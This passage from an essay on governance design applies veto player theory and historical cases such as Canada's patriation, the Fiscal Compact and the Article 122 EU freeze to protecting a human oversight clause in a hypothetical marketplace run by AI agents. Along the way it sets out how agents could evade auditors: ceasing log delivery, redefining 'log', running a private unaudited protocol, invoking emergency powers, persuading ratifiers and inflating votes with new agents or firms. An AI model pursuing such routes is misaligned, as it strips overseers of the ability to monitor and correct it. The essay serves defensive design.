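After a year without accidents and several annoying suspensions, the drivers may decide that 4 is enough. The core then shrinks from 3–7 to 3–4, which leaves the clause at 6 outside it. In Tsebelis's account of constitutional change, whatever was in the old core but isn't in the new one can change.

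The drivers now accept anything between 2 and 6, so the clause can fall to just above 2. The agents in the example would stop at 3, because that is their ideal. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, too, a proposer that could get more than it wants proposes its own ideal. Agents that wanted 0 would lower the clause to 2.1.

The drivers' new ideal is two points below the clause, but the clause could drop by almost four. A ratifier that becomes only a little more relaxed than the clause can therefore lose almost twice as much oversight as it meant to give up. At that moment it needs the right to propose amendments as well as the right to veto them, because drivers who could write the text would get the 4 they wanted.

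### Ratifiers who add nothing

The marketplace's charter also requires the consent of four of the five firms. Suppose all five firms want 5. With the clause at 6 and the drivers back at 7, the firms' veto makes no difference, because the drivers already refuse every change the agents would adopt. The veto would make no difference wherever the clause was on the scale. The firms' preferred value is between the agents' and the drivers', so the firms accept any change that both of those groups accept.

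Tsebelis calls this absorption. A veto player whose ideal lies inside the core formed by the others adds no constraint. The proof works on a map with any number of issues. Suppose the agents and the drivers both prefer some new text to the status quo. The line halfway between the two texts, at right angles to the path joining them, separates those who prefer the new text from those who prefer the status quo. The agents and the drivers are both on the new text's side, so every point between them is too, including the firms' ideal. The firms must therefore also prefer the new text.

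Tsebelis gives an example from French politics. The president's power to refuse government ordinances hardly matters when the president and the parliamentary majority come from the same camp. It became a real constraint in 1986, when President François Mitterrand, a Socialist, faced a right-wing majority and refused to sign its ordinances.

The number of ratifiers therefore matters much less than where their ideals lie. Adding ten ratifiers with ideals between 3 and 7 would not protect the clause, but it would require ten more signatures.

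But a ratifier who adds nothing today may be useful later. When the drivers' ideal drops to 4, the firms at 5 become the strictest party. They accept nothing below 4, so the agents can push the clause only to just above 4 and not to 3. The firms therefore protect against a change of mind by the drivers, but only if the firms don't change their minds at the same time, which is another reason to choose ratifiers with different interests. An absorbed ratifier's veto can also matter again when the map includes more issues. For example, the firms may fall between the agents and the drivers on access to logs but want slower suspensions than either.

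A ratifier is most dangerous when it wants what the agents want. If the drivers' ideal is also 3, the core is a single point, and the clause falls from 6 to 3 with a valid signature. This could happen without bribery or threats, for example if the association's chair learns about each amendment only from the agents' summary. The ratifiers need other sources of information, such as accident figures, auditors' reports, or conversations with drivers whose loads went wrong.

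### Four premises

The argument that outside consent locks an oversight clause rests on four premises:

1. The amendment rule is the only way to change the clause.
2. Something that the agents don't control enforces the amendment rule.
3. The consent is the humans' own.
4. The humans prefer to keep the clause.

If all four premises are true, the agents can't vote the clause away. Veto player theory supports this inference only if the last premise is strengthened so that the humans prefer the clause to *every* text that the agents would adopt, which means the win set is empty. With the clause at 9, the drivers preferred keeping it to abolishing it, but they still signed a text at 5.1.

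A drafter can use the theory to check this for any set of ideals. The theory takes those ideals as given, so it can't establish that the drivers want 7 or will still want it next year. The evidence on whether it predicts how often real constitutions change is also disputed.

Two rules from Tsebelis help check the premise that there is no other way to change the clause. An additional requirement never makes the core smaller, and an alternative procedure never makes it larger. The second rule is the greater concern, because a clause is locked only if it is locked under every available procedure. If the agents can also weaken the audits through the budget, with 70 votes and nobody else's consent, the core shrinks from 3–7 to the agents' own ideal of 3, however many ratifiers the amendment rule requires.

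The theory shows how much an alternative procedure would weaken the veto, but it assumes that the drafter has found every such procedure. People blocked by a veto tend to look for a way around it. After Mitterrand's refusal, the French government put the same measures through parliament as ordinary laws, which he couldn't veto. Tsebelis expects something similar on a larger scale, arguing that a political system that can't change its policies may end up with a new government or regime.

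The theory assumes enforcement because it relies on the core, a concept from cooperative game theory, which takes for granted that parties can enforce whatever they agree. *Constitutional Rigidity Matters* (Tsebelis, 2021) limits its index of how hard constitutions are to amend to 94 democracies, because elsewhere the constitution may have nothing to do with what actually happens. A marketplace run by software agents, with no courts or police of its own, could easily resemble the countries left out of the index.

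The theory also assumes that the humans' consent is their own, since it takes each party's preferences as given. If that assumption is wrong and a ratifier has adopted the agents' views, the absorption rule implies that the ratifier's veto protects nothing.

### If nobody enforces the rule

Suppose the arbitrator has no power over the agents and no court takes an interest in the marketplace. Would the agents still respect the ratifiers' veto? Governments in international organisations face a similar problem, because no police force can make an outvoted government comply. Maggi and Morelli model this problem in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (working paper, 2003; published in the American Economic Review, 2006).

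In the model, the members of an organisation vote on a joint project that works only if all of them take part. A marketplace version might be a common payment system for the five firms. If all five adopt it, each gains 10. Adopting it costs a firm 4 if the system suits it and 20 if it doesn't, so a firm comes out either 6 ahead or 10 behind. If four firms are in favour, they gain 24 together and the fifth loses 10, so the project is worth doing. If only three are in favour, the gain of 18 is less than the loss of 20. Maggi and Morelli's formula for the best threshold gives the same answer:

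(20 − 10) / (20 − 4) × 5 ≈ 3.1, rounded up to 4.

With someone to enforce the vote, four out of five is the best rule. Without enforcement, the outvoted firm has to accept a loss of 10 voluntarily. It will do so only if it would lose more later, when the others respond by ending their cooperation. The condition is

10 ≤ δ / (1 − δ) × U,

where U is a firm's average gain per vote under the rule, and δ, the discount factor, is the weight that the firm gives to the next vote compared with this one. If each project suits each firm with probability 0.8, independently of the others, U is about 3.1 and δ has to be at least 0.76. For less patient firms the four-fifths rule breaks down, and the best rule left is unanimity. Unanimity needs no enforcement, because nobody ever has to act against their own interest.

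Maggi and Morelli use this to explain why so many international organisations give every member a veto. They also show that an organisation may do best by requiring unanimity on sensitive questions and only a majority on technical ones, where an outvoted member has less reason to defect. This fits a charter that protects the oversight clause and lets the agents decide on the code for refrigerated loads.

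A veto seems to be the one rule that needs no outside enforcer, but this result depends on the assumption that the project fails if anyone stays out. Near the end of the paper, Maggi and Morelli drop this assumption, and a "coalition of the willing" then goes ahead without the dissenters, much as other EU countries adopted the euro without Britain. In that case, a veto only protects its holder from having to join and doesn't stop the others.

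Whether the agents can remove the auditors without the drivers' consent depends on how the marketplace works technically. If the agents send their logs to the auditors every night, 70 agents can just stop sending them, even if the drivers refuse consent. If the marketplace's servers copy every message to the auditors automatically, and only a person chosen by the arbitrator can change that setting, the agents can't remove the auditors without that person's help. Similarly, an auditor who can only ask an agent to stop depends on its cooperation, unlike one who can cancel the credentials it needs to sign contracts. The drafter should therefore arrange things so that oversight continues by default and ends only if a human acts.

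Maggi and Morelli's model also implies that majority decisions hold up better without enforcement when members vote often and usually agree, and software agents are likely to do both. A firm that votes once a year and gives next year a weight of 0.76 is just patient enough for the four-fifths rule to hold. If it voted every week, the same impatience would give a weight of about 0.995 per vote, and the rule would hold easily. By this logic, 70 agents that decided to ignore the ratifiers could probably get the other 30 to comply without any outside help. This stretches the model a long way, since it describes governments that have equal votes and don't know which side of future questions they will be on. Still, a drafter shouldn't count on dissenting agents to uphold the clause.

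Maggi and Morelli conjecture, without proof, that if some members would lose less than others from a break-up, the best self-enforcing rule may give a veto to those members alone. On this view, the drivers' association is in a fairly good position, because the agents have nothing to sell if the drivers stop driving. The firms can cut off their agents' money. A trust whose members own and supply nothing has no such leverage, so a charter that names one as ratifier depends entirely on somebody else to enforce the trust's refusals.

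## Keeping human ratifiers able to refuse

The drivers' veto protects the oversight clause only if the drivers' consent is their own. That can fail even without bribes or forged signatures. A ratifier may sign out of habit, because it has many other texts to read, because an agent persuaded it, or because it wants weaker audits itself.

### Fifty years of automatic consent

Until 1982, only the UK Parliament could amend the main parts of Canada's constitution, which were in a British statute, the British North America Act 1867. Canadians had asked for the power to stay in London when Britain gave its dominions legislative independence in 1931. They had not agreed on an amending procedure of their own, and the provinces did not want the federal parliament to be able to rewrite the division of powers alone.

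London never refused an amendment request from Ottawa. A Canadian government White Paper noted in 1965 that the UK Parliament had enacted every amendment Canada had requested, and British ministers regularly told MPs that complying was "in accordance with precedent". In *The United Kingdom Parliament and the British North America Acts*, his 1980 evidence to a House of Commons committee, Geoffrey Marshall traced this belief to the 1940s, when amendments had raised no comparable dispute. Later ministers repeated the formula without much thought.

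The hard case came in October 1980, when Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau announced that he would ask London for a Canadian amending procedure, an end to Britain's role, and a Charter of Rights that would bind the provinces. Eight of the ten provinces eventually opposed the plan. Trudeau's government published a paper arguing that the UK Parliament had to pass whatever the federal parliament requested and could not "look behind" the request. Margaret Thatcher had decided in June to support him, before she knew how strongly the provinces might object.

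Marshall answered that the precedents showed only that one or two provinces couldn't stop an amendment that hardly touched provincial powers. None involved a majority of provinces opposing a change to those powers. He also argued that if London always complied with Ottawa's requests, Ottawa would have the power that the provinces had refused it in 1931.

The marketplace could make the same mistake. Once the drivers' association has signed thirty harmless corrections, the agents can describe its consent as a formality, and its own chair may come to agree. But that record is no evidence that the association must sign a harmful amendment.

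Advice from outside the British government broke the habit, more or less by luck. *Patriation and Patrimony* (2015), a lecture by the committee's legal adviser, John Finnis, recounts that the Foreign Office had talked the committee's chairman out of an inquiry into Cyprus. The chairman was looking for another subject when Quebec's representative in London, who was entertaining MPs that month, approached him about Canada. The committee appointed Finnis, heard three independent British experts, and reported in January 1981 that Parliament would breach its responsibilities if it passed such a request over the opposition of a substantial number of provinces.

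The Supreme Court of Canada ruled on 28 September 1981. According to the Canadian Encyclopedia's *Patriation Reference*, the court found that Ottawa could legally proceed without the provinces' consent but would breach a constitutional convention, an unwritten rule that politicians treat as binding. The judges split seven to two on the law and six to three on the convention, which they declined to enforce. Trudeau went back to the provinces and reached a deal in November with nine of them, all but Quebec. The UK Parliament enacted the deal the following March, so it never refused, and nobody can be sure that it would have.

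Canada had a good argument that a foreign parliament had no business judging the merits of an independent country's constitution. The agents can't make that argument, because the drivers are in the charter specifically to judge the merits.

In 1980 the Canadian government, which wanted the amendment, argued that Britain's consent should be automatic, and British ministers were soon repeating its wording to their own parliament. Each ratifier should therefore have money for an adviser whom it chooses and whom neither the agents nor the firms can dismiss. The charter can also state that past consents create no duty to consent again.

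### Fifty requests in one session

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 testers, through a research vendor, to do coding work. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

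Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing the requests with an automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where they had little at stake, so people guarding their own systems may do better than 13.6%. Low stakes are less likely to explain the drop from 17% to 5%, because they were the same throughout.

Users treat plans differently, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents for a whole piece of work. Rejecting a plan often means asking for a change, so the difference arises partly because users are answering a different question. Still, it fits the idea that people think harder about one whole document than about a stream of fragments, and charter amendments can be presented either way.

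Tired users also turn off some or all approval requests. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that approve certain commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. An overworked drivers' association would be similarly tempted to give standing consent to "technical corrections", which would let the agents decide what counts as technical. The charter should forbid ratifiers from consenting in advance or to a whole class of amendments.

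Another source of error is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion against one's own evidence. In an experiment that Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced readers classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced readers did better when it was wrong, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 45%.

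This suggests that a ratifier should read the amendment and write down a first opinion before opening the agents' summary. It can do this only if the amendment is in ordinary language. The arbitrator can check the language by giving the text to three drivers with no software training and asking them about the worst case. For the exemption on busy days described earlier, the question would be "On a day with 60,000 loads, may an auditor suspend an agent?" If the drivers answer wrongly, the text goes back to the agents.

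The vendor's trick of swapping in a dangerous command would also work as a safeguard. Airports already do something similar, using software that inserts fake weapons into X-rays of real bags to keep screeners alert. Once or twice a year, the arbitrator could send the ratifiers a fake amendment that would gut the audits if it had legal effect. A ratifier that signed it would discover an embarrassing mistake without causing harm, and the marketplace would get a rough measure of how often its ratifiers refuse what they should.

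The charter still needs human ratifiers, even if a classifier catches 89% of dangerous commands and people catch 13.6%. A classifier would be useful for warning ratifiers about suspicious wording. But if it replaced them, agents could keep testing drafts against it until one passed, and the decision would no longer be a human one. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, and deleting the auditors' powers is closer to such a change than to an ordinary command.

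### When an agent makes the case

Agents that want a ratifier's signature can also argue for it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes without being told which, and rated their agreement again.

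The human persuaders included winners of a persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat on a neutral subject did, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters. After two four-hour sessions of practice against the AI, 43 of the debaters still moved opinion by 4.1 points less than the AI did. Among people who began by opposing the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the type of persuader.

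If three ratifiers oppose an amendment and an agent persuades each of them with probability 0.48, all three would end up in favour 11% of the time. That is probably too high, because a ratifier who answers to drivers should be harder to persuade than a survey participant with no stake in the policy. But the agent can come back for a second conversation, which could raise the figure.

The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held it to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. Accuracy mattered much less, because participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones and both kinds were about equally persuasive.

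A charter can use this by capping what the agents may send, say at one page per amendment, and giving the auditors a page to reply. The agents would still be persuasive, since even the slowed-down AI was as good as a coached champion debater, but an opponent could keep up and a reader could check each claim. Requiring agents to identify themselves would do less. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

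The evidence for a waiting period as a remedy is mixed. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. These results don't show that a month is long enough. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that conversations with a chatbot had reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that the effect had not shrunk after two months.

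A month's wait is still useful because it gives the auditors time to answer and the drivers time to ask colleagues whose loads went wrong. The auditors and colleagues may be more persuasive than the study would suggest, because its persuaders were all strangers to their audience, and the researchers warn that AI's advantage may not hold against someone the audience already knows and trusts. A charter that relies on persuasion wearing off would need to ask the ratifiers again much later.

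### Ratifiers who want the looser rule

Some ratifiers will read an amendment carefully, resist persuasion and still sign it because the weaker rule suits them. In 2026, an AI company faced this kind of choice about its own safety rules.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, sets out which safeguards the company needs as its models become more dangerous. It originally included a pledge to pause if the safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In exchange, the company promised to publish safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

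Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that it would help no one if the company stopped training models while its competitors carried on. Anthropic also argued that its danger thresholds had proved hard to measure, and that no company could meet the strictest security requirements without government help. These are serious reasons. If a careful developer stops and the others don't, the careless ones may end up ahead.

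Chris Painter of METR, which measures what AI models can do, welcomed the public reports but worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. A more basic objection is that a pledge to pause is needed mainly when competition gives a company strong reasons not to pause, so exempting companies without a lead removes most of the pledge's force.

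The policy let Anthropic's board change it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. No outsider had to agree, so the people who weighed the reasons for dropping the pledge also ran the company it constrained. Those reasons may still have been sound, and an outside ratifier might have accepted them, but Anthropic would have had to convince someone who gained nothing from the change.

The freight firms could make nearly the same argument, that loads will move to marketplaces that audit less and that strict audits protect nobody if they go unused. The argument may be true, but the firms would save money whether or not it is, so their consent is weak evidence.

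The drivers' association can also have its own interests. For example, its chair may want faster bookings before an election. Ratifiers should therefore have to publish what they expect to gain from an amendment when they sign it. They can also tie the looser rule to the reason the agents or firms gave for it. If the reason is that a rival marketplace has no audits, the amendment can state that the old text returns when the rival introduces them, which firms should accept if that was their real reason.

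### How small errors add up

Even honest, independent ratifiers make mistakes. Suppose three of them each refuse a harmful amendment 80% of the time and accept a useful one 90% of the time. If all three must consent, a harmful amendment passes 0.8% of the time (0.2³) and a useful one passes 73% of the time (0.9³).

If two of the three are enough, a harmful amendment passes when exactly two err or all three do:

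3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%.

The same calculation with 0.9 gives 97% for useful amendments. On a single vote, the looser rule looks attractive because it passes 24 more useful amendments in a hundred and fewer than ten more harmful ones.

However, the agents can submit more than one amendment. The queue suggested earlier, which holds ten amendments for 90 days each, would let them submit about 40 a year. If all of these amendments are harmful, the risk accumulates as it did with weekly resubmission.

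| | One harmful proposal | At least one of 4 | At least one of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three must consent | 0.8% | 3% | 27% |
| Two of three suffice | 10.4% | 36% | 99% |
| All three rely on one summary that misleads them together 20% of the time | 20% | 59% | over 99.9% |

When the ratifiers share a summary, the number of consents required makes no difference, as with firms that think alike, even though each ratifier still refuses 80% of harmful amendments.

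The sharing doesn't need to be complete. Suppose that each ratifier still errs 20% of the time, but in one case in a hundred the summary fools all three at once. In the other 99 cases they err independently, each with probability 0.19/0.99, or about 19%. A harmful amendment then passes with probability

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.192³ ≈ 1.7%,

and the chance that at least one of 40 gets through rises from 27% to 50%. A summary that fails this rarely would look excellent in ordinary use.

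Better ratifiers help a lot if their errors are independent. If three ratifiers each refuse 95% of harmful amendments, the chance that at least one of 40 harmful amendments gets past all three is only 0.5%. They can't achieve this if they rely on a shared source, however hard each of them works. So the advisers shouldn't all read the same document or use the same language model, particularly the one the agents run on. The drivers' adviser might start from accident reports and the firms' lawyers from the contract terms.

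The 80% figure may be optimistic. If three people each refused a dangerous request only 13.6% of the time, as the testers did, all three would approve it 64% of the time. A ratifier who sees four amendments a year works under far better conditions than a tester who has just clicked through fifty prompts, which is another reason to keep the number of amendments small.

The calculation assumes that all 40 proposals are harmful, which is the worst case, and that a ratifier learns nothing from seeing the same trick twice. A ratifier who catches one attempt will probably read the next more suspiciously. But an agent majority can also learn, since it sees every refusal.

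A limit of four proposals a year therefore has a larger effect than any other single change in the table, cutting the chance under unanimity from 27% to 3%. It has little downside as long as it covers only amendments that need outside consent, which excludes corrections to the freight codes. But it could block an urgent repair late in the year, so the ratifiers should be able to invite a fifth proposal.

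### Consent on trial

People may be better at noticing that something has gone wrong than at predicting it from a text. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps than new users but interrupted the agent more often. Some of those interruptions were surely about style or speed, so this is weak evidence, but it does suggest asking ratifiers to decide a second time after they have seen an amendment in effect.

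An amendment could take effect for a trial year, during which a ratifier may withdraw its consent. At the end of the year, the old text returns unless the ratifiers sign again. The drivers lose nothing by refusing, because the old oversight clause remains the fallback, which it would not if the clause itself had an expiry date.

A year is long enough to include the busy season. The second signature also comes at about the point when, in the follow-up survey, most of the AI's persuasive effect had gone, provided that the one-page limit still applies to whatever the agents send in the meantime. The wait does little harm to useful amendments because they are in force throughout.

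Suppose a trial exposes half of the harmful amendments that get through. If there are four proposals a year and every ratifier relies on the same misleading summary, the trial cuts the chance that at least one harmful amendment becomes permanent within a year from 59% to 34%. That is still far too high, so a trial can't make up for ratifiers who all depend on the same source.

Some amendments would make evidence against them harder to find. If the agents limit the auditors to one log in ten, a year without scandals may only mean that any problems were in logs nobody read. The marketplace should keep recording everything during the trial, and the auditors should read the remaining logs before the second signature to find out what the sample missed.

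The charter must also spell out the right to withdraw, because silence on this point has caused trouble before. Ohio and New Jersey tried to take back their ratifications of the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution in 1868, and Congress counted both states anyway. Five states voted in the 1970s to rescind their ratification of the Equal Rights Amendment, and no court ever gave a final answer on whether they could. The marketplace could add this to clause 4:

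> The agents may submit up to four amendments a year for outside consent, and more if the ratifiers ask for them. With each amendment, the agents and the auditors may send the ratifiers one page of argument. A ratifier may consent only to a specific text, and no earlier than 30 days after receiving it. Past consents do not oblige a ratifier to consent again. An amendment takes effect for a trial year. A ratifier may withdraw its consent at any time during that year, and if the remaining consents no longer suffice, the old text returns at once. The old text also returns at the end of the year unless the required ratifiers consent again.

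The right to withdraw gives ratifiers a new way to demand favours. A firm could threaten in the eleventh month to pull out unless the other firms send it more loads. A ratifier loses its veto if it takes money for its signature, and this rule should also cover withdrawals and favours.

Restoring the old text also does not bring back everything an amendment has destroyed. Auditors who lose their jobs in January will have found other jobs by December, and deleted logs are gone. During the trial, the marketplace should keep the logs and continue paying the auditors.

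## Closing the legal routes around the consent rule

The draft charter gives the drivers' association and the firms time, advice and several chances to refuse consent. These protect the oversight clause only if someone asks for their consent. Governments have changed protected rules without the required consent, often without any amendment, by giving old words a new meaning, making the rule elsewhere, changing who could vote, or replacing the document with a new one.

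### New meanings for old words

Article 27(3) of the UN Charter requires nine votes for Security Council decisions on non-procedural matters, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". The Council soon stopped treating a permanent member's abstention as a veto, although the article, read literally, makes it one. In April 1946 the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, abstained on a resolution about Franco's Spain so that it could pass. He said his abstention was not to be a precedent, but it became one.

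The Soviet government missed a chance to use its veto in 1950. It was boycotting the UN Security Council because Taiwan's government still held China's seat, and in its absence the Council recommended military help for South Korea. Moscow protested that the decision was void without its vote, but the other members treated its absence like an abstention. The Soviet delegate returned in August.

South Africa raised the same point twenty years later. When the Council asked the International Court of Justice about South Africa's continued presence in Namibia, South Africa replied that the request was invalid because two permanent members had abstained. The Court rejected this argument in its *Advisory Opinion of 21 June 1971*. It found that Council presidents and members, particularly the permanent members, had long and uniformly treated a voluntary abstention as no obstacle to adopting a resolution,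 and that a permanent member could stop a resolution by voting against it. The Court noted that this practice had continued after the 1965 amendment of Article 27. That amendment had gone through the whole Article 108 procedure and left the words "concurring votes" unchanged.

The permanent members had little reason to object, since each could still block a resolution and could now also let one pass without endorsing it. South Africa had a reason to object, but it had no veto, and the practice was already a quarter of a century old.

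In the marketplace, the agents can make ordinary rules below the charter by majority vote. Suppose they adopt a technical rule on file formats that defines "log" as the record of concluded contracts. The unamended charter still lets the auditors read all the logs, but the busy auditors accept the smaller files. Two years later a load of medicine spoils, and the auditors ask for the messages between the agents involved. The agents cite the rule and the two years without a complaint. An arbitrator who reasoned like the judges in 1971 might well agree with them.

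The charter should therefore provide that ordinary rules can't define its words, and that neither practice nor silence changes what they mean. Where a protected word is unclear, the arbitrator should choose the reading that lets the auditors see and stop more. Auditors could abuse this rule by calling a firm's payroll a log, but the arbitrator can refuse a reading the words don't support. The auditors should also use each of their powers regularly, for example by reading one complete message history a month, so that no contrary practice develops.

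This has a drawback. The abstention practice was sensible, and a Council bound to the literal text would have passed fewer resolutions. Agents who find a sensible new reading of the charter would have to propose it as an amendment. That takes longer, but the ratifiers would at least see it.

### Making the rule somewhere else

At the EU summit of 8 and 9 December 2011, most governments wanted to write stricter budget rules into the EU treaties. David Cameron, the British prime minister, refused because he had not obtained the safeguards he wanted for Britain's financial industry. Because Britain had vetoed an EU treaty, other governments made an international one instead (House of Commons Library, 2012). All 27 EU states except Britain and the Czech Republic signed this Treaty on Stability, Coordination and Governance, known as the Fiscal Compact, on 2 March 2012.

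The drafters also made sure that no single state could hold up the new treaty. It needed ratification by 12 of the 17 euro countries, and according to UNSW's *EU Fiscal Compact Enters Into Force*, Finland became the twelfth on 21 December 2012. The treaty took effect on 1 January 2013, with five euro countries yet to ratify. Ireland again held a referendum, but this time voters knew that a No would only keep Ireland out of the treaty and deny it access to the new bailout fund. About 60% voted Yes.

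The British veto worked in that the EU treaties stayed as they were and Britain took on no new obligations. But the Fiscal Compact used the EU's own institutions. The European Commission reports on whether each state has written the balanced-budget rule into national law, and the EU's Court of Justice can fine a state that hasn't. British ministers had insisted that the institutions belonged to all 27 members. By the time of Parallel Parliament's *Treaty on Stability, Co-ordination and Governance Debate* (2012), they were stressing that the treaty was "outside" the EU, and the opposition said it could no longer tell what the government's position was. The other governments also planned to incorporate the treaty into EU law, an intention Kreilinger (2012) finds in the drafts from the second version on. They allowed five years for this but had not done it when the deadline passed in January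 2018.

Agents could copy this with a second charter. For example, eighty agents from four firms could sign a "fast-lane protocol" with its own bidding rules and private messages that no auditor reads. They wouldn't need 70 votes, because they wouldn't be changing the marketplace's charter. The drivers would still have the right to refuse amendments, but they couldn't use it to block the protocol. The protocol is attractive because its members can keep using the marketplace's payments, its carrier ratings and the credentials agents use to sign contracts.

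So the charter should let payments and credentials work only for contracts whose whole negotiation the auditors can read, whatever rules the parties have agreed among themselves. Each firm should also accept, as a condition of joining, that the oversight clause covers all freight business between members. The protocol's members could still talk privately about matters such as the weather, but they couldn't get paid for a load they had agreed in private.

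### Choosing a procedure without a veto

A government can also get around a consent rule by acting under a different article of the same charter. The EU froze the reserves of Russia's central bank in 2022 as a sanction. Sanctions belong to foreign policy and need unanimous renewal every six months, so any member government could have ended the freeze by refusing once. On 12 December 2025 the Council of the European Union, made up of the member states' ministers, moved the freeze to Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows measures against severe economic difficulties by qualified majority.

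*Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (Council of the European Union, 2025) prohibits any transfer of about €210 billion in Russian reserves until Russia has ended the war and provided reparations, and Russia's actions no longer seriously threaten the EU's economy. The Commission reviews the ban every year, but it stays in force without renewal, and lifting it takes a qualified majority. Even a sizeable minority of governments can therefore no longer end the freeze, which a single government could do before.

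Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, called the step unlawful, but Article 122 gave him no veto. According to *Article 122 TFEU* (Kreilinger, 2025), Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta reportedly added a statement that the decision should not become a precedent for avoiding unanimity. Gromyko's similar statement in 1946 had achieved nothing, and only three days after this one, Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, suggested using the same article for a loan to Ukraine based on the frozen reserves. EU leaders chose another way to finance the loan. Kreilinger counts five regulations under Article 122 in the twelve years after the Lisbon Treaty took effect, and six in 2022 and 2023.

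The legal argument for the switch has some merit. According to the regulation, the EU's average growth in 2022 and 2023 was 1.9 percentage points a year below the earlier forecast, and releasing the reserves would fund more war and sabotage, which would cost the EU even more. But Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues that the freeze is still mainly foreign policy and that the Council had no power to adopt it under an economic article. Many measures have more than one purpose, so a majority that is free to decide which purpose to rely on can often choose the procedure as well.

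Russia's central bank sued on 27 February 2026, and Kyiv Independent's *Battle over Russia's frozen assets reaches EU's General Court* reports that it argued, among other things, that the freeze needed unanimity. The case was still pending in October, when the court let twelve member states and the Commission join on the Council's side, according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI. The freeze has applied throughout. Hungary had also sued, in a separate dispute over military aid that the EU pays for with interest on the reserves. Kyiv Independent's *Top EU court throws out Orban-era attempt to block funds for Ukraine* reports that the judges dismissed that case on 9 September 2026 because they had no jurisdiction over such a foreign policy decision.

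A freight marketplace also needs emergency powers for storms or cyberattacks, and letting 60 agents use them would be reasonable. But those 60 could decide that copying every message to the auditors slows the servers down and stop it "until traffic returns to normal", and they would also decide when traffic is normal.

Clause 1 already requires the ratifiers' consent for any amendment that weakens the auditors. Budgets and emergency measures that weaken them should require it too. Real emergencies may occasionally require a pause in the copying, and the auditors can be trusted to grant one for 48 hours. The arbitrator must also have jurisdiction over every dispute about which procedure applies. Otherwise the ratifiers could face a court that can't hear their case, as happened in Hungary.

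### Changing who counts

South Africa's constitution of 1909, a British statute, protected the voting rights of men in the Cape province whom the law classified as Coloured. Parliament could remove those rights only if two thirds of all members of both houses agreed in a joint sitting, and changing this requirement took the same majority. In 1951 the National Party government moved these voters to a separate roll with ordinary majorities in each house. The Appellate Division, then the highest court, unanimously struck the law down in *Harris v Minister of the Interior* in March 1952. Parliament responded by making itself a court with power to overrule the judges, and the judges struck that down as well. The government then tried twice to get two thirds in a joint sitting and failed both times.

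Parliament could change the composition of the Senate by ordinary law. In 1955 the government enlarged it from 48 to 89 members and changed how they were chosen, which gave the National Party 77 of them. With its 94 of the 159 seats in the lower house, the party then had 171 of the 248 votes in a joint sitting, more than the 166 needed for a two-thirds majority. A joint sitting put the 1951 law back into force in 1956.

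The two-thirds rule had made the opposition parties' votes necessary, but now they could vote against the bill without being able to block it. White women founded the Black Sash to protest against the Senate law, and it became a lasting civil rights organisation. Two voters went to court, but the government had also raised the number of appeal judges who heard such cases to eleven and appointed five new ones. The court upheld the enlarged Senate by ten votes to one. The majority held that Parliament had the power to change the Senate and that its motive didn't matter. Oliver Schreiner, the one dissenter, thought that a Senate created to supply the missing votes was not the kind of house the constitution provided for.

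The marketplace's clause 5 protects the rules on membership, so the agents can't rewrite them without outside consent. But admitting a firm under the existing rules isn't an amendment. Suppose two of the five firms refuse to weaken the audits. The charter requires four fifths of the firms, and three of five is too few. If the marketplace admits *n* friendly firms, the requirement is met once

(3 + n) / (5 + n) ≥ 0.8, which gives n ≥ 5.

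Five new firms would make it eight of ten. They can be tiny and may have valid paperwork. The drivers' association would still have to consent, unless its membership rules let the new firms' employees join.

New agents are even easier to create than new firms. If 60 of the 100 agents support an amendment, a firm can create 34 more in an afternoon. If those vote the same way, support rises to 94 of 134, just over 70%.

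Giving each firm a fixed number of votes, however many agents it runs, stops a firm from gaining votes by adding agents. The charter can also count ratifications only from firms that joined at least two years before the agents adopted the amendment. That wait would not have stopped a government as patient as South Africa's, so the charter should also cap the number of firms that can ratify and let only the existing ratifiers raise the cap. To protect arbitration in the same way, it should fix the number of arbitrators and keep new ones from hearing disputes that began before their appointment.

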